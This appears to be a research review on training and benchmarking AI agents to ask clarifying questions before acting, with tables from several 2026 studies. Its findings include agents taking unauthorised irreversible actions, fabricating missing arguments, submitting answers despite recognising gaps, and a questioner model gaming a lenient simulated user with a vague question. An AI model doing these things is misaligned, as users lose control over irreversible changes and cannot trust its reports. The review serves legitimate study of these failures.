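An agent that asked about every uncertainty would be safe but not very useful. To compare asking with the alternatives, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, saved a simulated environment at 1,036 points in agents' work. They tried every available kind of action from each point: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. The agent then carried on as usual. The score was 1 for completing the task, minus penalties for the interaction and for unauthorised irreversible actions.

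Always asking scored 0.165 below the best fixed policy. Only one policy scored lower, which was always making the irreversible change, at 0.210 below the best. Always looking something up scored only 0.007 below the best. Asking scored low partly because the researchers set a penalty for each question. The results for individual decisions were also very noisy. When the researchers repeated the trials three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

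They also adapted the Calibrate-Then-Act rule to this environment. It overrode the agent at every decision, made the conversations longer, and scored 0.144 below a controller that Liu and colleagues had trained to step in at about a fifth of decisions. This suggests that constant second-guessing can itself hurt performance, though it wasn't a test of the full method. The trained controller's higher score doesn't mean it is safer, because the agent took more unauthorised irreversible actions with it than without it.

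Asking one question can also delay the answer to another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one human. An agent that searches for an answer uses its own time and leaves the person free to help with the other tasks. If it has to ask, it can do other work while it waits.

A question is worth more when its answer settles several calls. Suppose the office manager wants ten accounts archived, with *p* = 0.95 and *L* = 1 for each, and no test is available. For a single account, a question was worth at most 0.035. But all ten calls depend on the same guess about `hard`, so one answer settles them all and is worth ten times as much, 0.35. If the cost of asking is 0.3, the agent should ask once before it archives the first account.

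## Training models to ask before acting

Current models often act without asking, even when the benefit of asking would clearly outweigh the drawbacks. Researchers have trained several models to ask more often and to ask better questions, mostly by rewarding questions whose answers turn out to help. But nearly all of this training teaches models to ask what the user wants, not what an undocumented tool does.

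### How often models stop without special training

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail. In one task, the model has everything it needs and should act. In the other, something makes acting wrong, so the model should ask or refuse. A model passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random can't score above 25%.

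Two of the eight kinds of obstacle are close to the problems with `archive_user`. In one, the request lacks a necessary parameter, as when a user wants a patient's record sent to an address but doesn't name the patient. In the other, the action is ambiguous: "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. These are the percentages of pairs that six of the models got right. The last column counts only the pairs in which the model acted correctly when it should, and gives the share in which it also stopped when it should:

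| Model | Missing parameter | Ambiguous action | All eight kinds | Also stopped when it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 33.3 | 59.5 | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3 | 50.0 | 59.4 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 33.3 | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.4 | 50.0 | 48.7 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1 | 53.3 | 47.8 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 43.8 | 19.2 | 33.0 | 40.9 |

The 17 models averaged 51% for missing parameters and 39% for ambiguous actions. Each kind has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model tried each task once, so one pair can change a model's score by about three percentage points, and small differences mean little.

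The models did best, at 67%, when the tool they needed was missing altogether. The `archive_user` case is more like the harder ones, because the tool is listed and has a suitable name, but the model lacks information about what it does.

The stakes hardly affected whether a model stopped. When models should have stopped, they did so in 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information, even though, by the previous section's reasoning, a possible loss should make asking more attractive. Some models also stopped too late. Seven cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

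Liu and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents tended to fabricate missing arguments instead of asking for them. Xiong, Huang and colleagues also saw models make up deleted values, but those models had no chance to ask.

### Gaps that appear during the work

Agents can discover some gaps in their information only after starting a task. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information from each. In one database, for example, seven columns have similar labels, and nothing specifies which one holds the overall rating. The agent could call a tool named `ask_human`, which returned the missing information if the question was about one of these gaps and "irrelevant question" if it wasn't.

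With all the information in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for what was missing, it solved 39.3%. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. Solve rates were even lower on the programming tasks, at 9.4% for Claude and 1.3% for GPT-5.4. In the database tasks, Claude asked about 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.4 asked about 23%.

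When Claude could ask questions but not look at the database, it found only 11% of the gaps. An agent has to investigate to work out what to ask. The same is probably true of tools, since a model that has never looked at `archive_user`'s parameters can't ask what `hard` means.

A model that notices a gap in its information doesn't always ask about it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

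The researchers then trained Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning. A question about a real gap earned 0.3, and an irrelevant or repeated question cost 0.1. At the end of the task, the model also earned the share of the gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, each discovery is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. A question with probability *p* of finding a gap is worth asking when:

0.55*p* > 0.1(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.15

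This rule is lenient enough that training would, on average, reward a question with a one-in-five chance of being relevant, though a busy administrator might not think such a question worth answering.

Trinh and colleagues tested the trained model on 30 new tasks of each type. It asked about more of the gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved performance on programming tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. This is encouraging evidence that the skill transfers between types of task, although both types used the same `ask_human` tool.

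### Rewarding a question by its answer

In that training, the researchers had to list every gap in advance. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, avoid this with a method called CIGAsk, which judges a question by how much the reply helps. They trained small Qwen2.5 models to answer questions about financial tables, some of which were ambiguous. A user might ask for the "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. Training has four steps:

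1. The model attempts each question five times. In each attempt, it can ask the user up to three questions before it answers. GPT-4o plays the user and has a note of what the user meant.
2. A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without each reply.
3. The software rewards each attempt for the accuracy of the answer, the usefulness of each question, and the decision to ask or not.
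4. Training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely.

The second step gives a measure called counterfactual information gain. If *y* is the correct answer, *h* is the conversation before the reply, and *u* is the reply, then:

IG = ln *P*(*y* | *h*, *u*) − ln *P*(*y* | *h*)

The software limits IG to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3. Suppose the frozen copy gives the correct figure a probability of 0.4 before the reply:

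| Question | Reply | Probability after the reply | IG | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which period are you asking about?" | The end of 2019 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| "Could you provide more context?" | Repeats the request | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Any question | Gives the wrong year | 0.2 | −0.69, limited to −0.5 | −0.15 |

The probabilities are made up, but the first two questions come from the paper. An untrained model asked for more context, learned nothing and gave the wrong figure, while the trained model asked about the period and gave the right one.

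This credit can't teach a model when to ask, because an attempt with no questions earns no credit either way. Li and colleagues therefore add what they call an asymmetric ambiguity bonus, which uses labels for whether each request is ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The bonus for asking is 0.6 higher than for not asking when a request is ambiguous, and 0.3 lower when it is clear. Asking therefore has the higher expected bonus when the chance of ambiguity is above one in three.

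The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,952 questions and removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The score measures how closely the words of the answer match the correct ones, out of 100:

| Version | Score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, never asks | 31.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Untrained, always asks | 17.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Untrained, free to choose | 48.1 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
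| Trained to imitate example conversations | 58.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward only | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With question credit | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With ambiguity bonus | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| With both (CIGAsk) | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The untrained model asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. After it was trained to imitate conversations that contained questions, it never asked at all. The bonus did the most to make the model ask, and the credit made its questions more useful. When the model asked something, the score was 70.0 with the bonus alone and 76.8 with both rewards.

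Freezing the copy also mattered. When the model being trained scored its own questions, the final score was only 60.7, and the model asked a clarifying question for 23.3% of ambiguous requests. The researchers argue that the measure keeps shifting if the model being trained also computes its own reward. They trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

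Li and colleagues also applied CIGAsk to Gemma-2-9B to compare it with an earlier method, SGP, on the same model. CIGAsk scored 77.4 and SGP scored 72.6. CIGAsk asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones, while SGP did so on 42.9% and 20.6%. The comparison is approximate because the SGP figures come from the SGP paper, which used a different mix of questions.

### Asking during a customer-service task

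An agent that misunderstands a customer may exchange the wrong shoes, whereas answering a question about a table doesn't change anything. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to watch an agent in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. After each tool call, the small model either stays silent or asks the customer one question.

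Its reward resembles the one in CIGAsk, but measures the probability of the customer's whole goal instead of a single answer. The goal *G* is a short text of *L* tokens, and the reward is the average gain per token:

*R* = (1/*L*) × [ln *P*(*G* | history, question, reply) − ln *P*(*G* | history)]

In one example, a customer wants to exchange black shoes for grey ones and pay with a particular gift card. Before the model asks anything, the average log-probability per token is −3.265. If it asks whether the customer still wants the grey shoes, the customer says yes and the average falls to −3.319. The reward for this redundant question is −0.05, which is less than the zero the model earns by asking nothing. If it asks how the customer wants to pay, the reply contains the gift card number, the average rises to −2.615, and the reward is 0.65.

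The researchers trained the small model on the shop and tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, with Qwen3-8B as the agent:

| Who asks the questions | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, rewarded by a language model's rating of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, rewarded by information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
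| Nobody, but the customer explains everything at the start | 18.0% | 0 |

Training a model to ask questions that were rated highly made the agent less successful than it was with no questions at all. A question can read well and still get an answer the agent doesn't need.

Across five agents, the trained model raised the average from 23.6% to 27.0%. (The paper reports 27.3%, which doesn't match its figures for the five agents.) An untrained Qwen3-8B in the same role lowered the average to 23.0%. The measured improvement is small in absolute terms, at about two extra shop tasks and three extra airline tasks.

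Such questions can prevent only some failures. The last row of the table shows that this agent failed 82% of the tasks even when the customer had explained everything. Most of its failures must therefore have another cause, such as breaking the company's rules or misusing the tools.

### Two kinds of doubt

A model also needs to know what it is unsure about. Matsnev's method of giving separate numbers for the request and the next action relies on prompting alone, so it shows what a model can do without extra training when someone tells it to look for gaps. The gain varied widely between models. These are the F1 scores for asking at the right times in a simulated shop and a simulated household:

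| Model | Shop, one number | Shop, two numbers | Household, one number | Household, two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

Half of the tasks lacked a necessary detail, so an agent that always asked would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives:

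F1 = (2 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

Matsnev's method makes models ask much more often, but only three of the ten scores with two numbers are clearly above what a model would get by asking every time.

The extra instructions also reduced the average share of tasks completed across five sets, from 28.6% with one number to 27.0% with two. In tasks the model got right only with the simpler prompt, it had often spent much of its reasoning under the longer prompt on whether the request was complete and little on doing the task. Matsnev argues that training could avoid this and cites SAGE-Agent, in which reinforcement learning raised a small model's clarification accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%.

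### How trained models still ask badly

CIGAsk's trained Qwen model asks questions about 26% of clear requests. In the main dataset, 16% of requests are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 such requests, the model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 61% of the requests it queried would be clear. With the Gemma version, the share would be 17%. An agent that works for a company would probably meet even fewer ambiguous requests, which would make the share of needless questions larger.

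Li and colleagues found that a model sometimes wrote a question and then answered it itself instead of waiting for the user, or only restated the request. Removing the ambiguity bonus roughly doubled the rate of these failures.

A model trained with an overly helpful simulated user can learn to ask vague questions. In early training runs by Deng and colleagues, the simulated customer revealed the next part of its goal whenever the model asked, "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The small model soon asked almost nothing else, because the question earned a high reward even when the model hadn't worked out what information was missing. They then switched to a stricter customer who answers vague questions with "No, that's all."

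Unreliable answers cause the opposite problem. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-3B as the simulated user, CIGAsk's score fell from 79.5 to 67.7, and the model asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests. They checked eight of the weaker user's replies, and seven contradicted the intent it had been given. If asking rarely helps in training, a model learns not to ask. Real users fall somewhere between the two in reliability, and none of these experiments trained a model with real people.

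A useful question can also come too late. One airline customer wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600, but didn't say whether that limit covered the upgrade or the whole trip. The small model could have asked when the agent looked up the reservation, but it asked only after the agent had bought the upgrade. The small model can ask only after a tool call, so it couldn't prevent damage done by the first call. For example, asking about `hard` after the call to `archive_user` could be useless. Asking more often doesn't fix this. When Deng and colleagues forced the small model to ask more questions, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell.

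It is also unclear how well models keep asking when the task changes. Deng and colleagues' model improved results for the airline after training only on the shop, which is a good sign. Li and colleagues retrained CIGAsk for each of their three main datasets, so those results don't test transfer. On two sets of general-knowledge questions it had never seen, CIGAsk asked for clarification on 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions. Li and colleagues interpret this as restraint, but the second set, NQ Open, comes from the same source as AmbigNQ, a training dataset in which 79% of the questions are ambiguous. If a similar share of NQ Open is ambiguous, the model mostly failed to ask when it should have.

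### When the user doesn't know either

In all these experiments, the person the model is talking to has the missing information. Deng and colleagues even instruct the small model to ask only about what the user intends. Trinh and colleagues come closest to testing an undocumented tool, since which of seven columns holds the overall rating is a fact about the system. But calling `ask_human` can still fill every gap that the researchers created.

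A model trained this way may learn that the user is always the right person to ask. If it asks the office manager whether `hard` should be true or false, the manager can admit to not knowing, guess from the name as the model would have done, or tell the model to use its judgement. A guess is the most dangerous reply because the model can then treat its assumption as confirmed.

None of these methods rewards a model for reading documentation or for finding the person who runs a tool. Training methods do exist for some related skills. Tajdini and colleagues trained models to follow a description when there is one, Ding and colleagues trained a model to test a file's format before relying on it, and *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* trains models to make trial calls.

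The information-gain formula could combine these skills, because it doesn't depend on where the information comes from. Suppose a frozen model gives the correct setting, `hard=true`, a probability of 0.2:

| Step before the call | Result | Probability of `hard=true` | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the office manager | "I don't know" | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ask the administrator | "True keeps the account for good" | 0.9 | 1.50 |
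| Read the manual | The same rule | 0.9 | 1.50 |
| Archive a test account | "ok", with no deletion date | 0.2 | 0 |

If training penalised each step, the model would learn to check the manual before interrupting the administrator, and to skip tests that can't reveal the answer. The training tasks would need simulated people who know different things, including some who are confidently wrong, and tools whose behaviour only sometimes matches their names. The developer has each tool's code and so knows the right answer, which would make the tasks easier to build.

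CIGAsk's ambiguity bonus would be harder to adapt. It requires each request to be labeled ambiguous or clear, and most tool descriptions leave something unspecified. If a model received a bonus of 0.3 for asking about any gap, it would ask about a search's page size as readily as about deleting an account. The bonus would have to grow with the harm a wrong guess could do, so someone would have to estimate that harm for every tool used in training.
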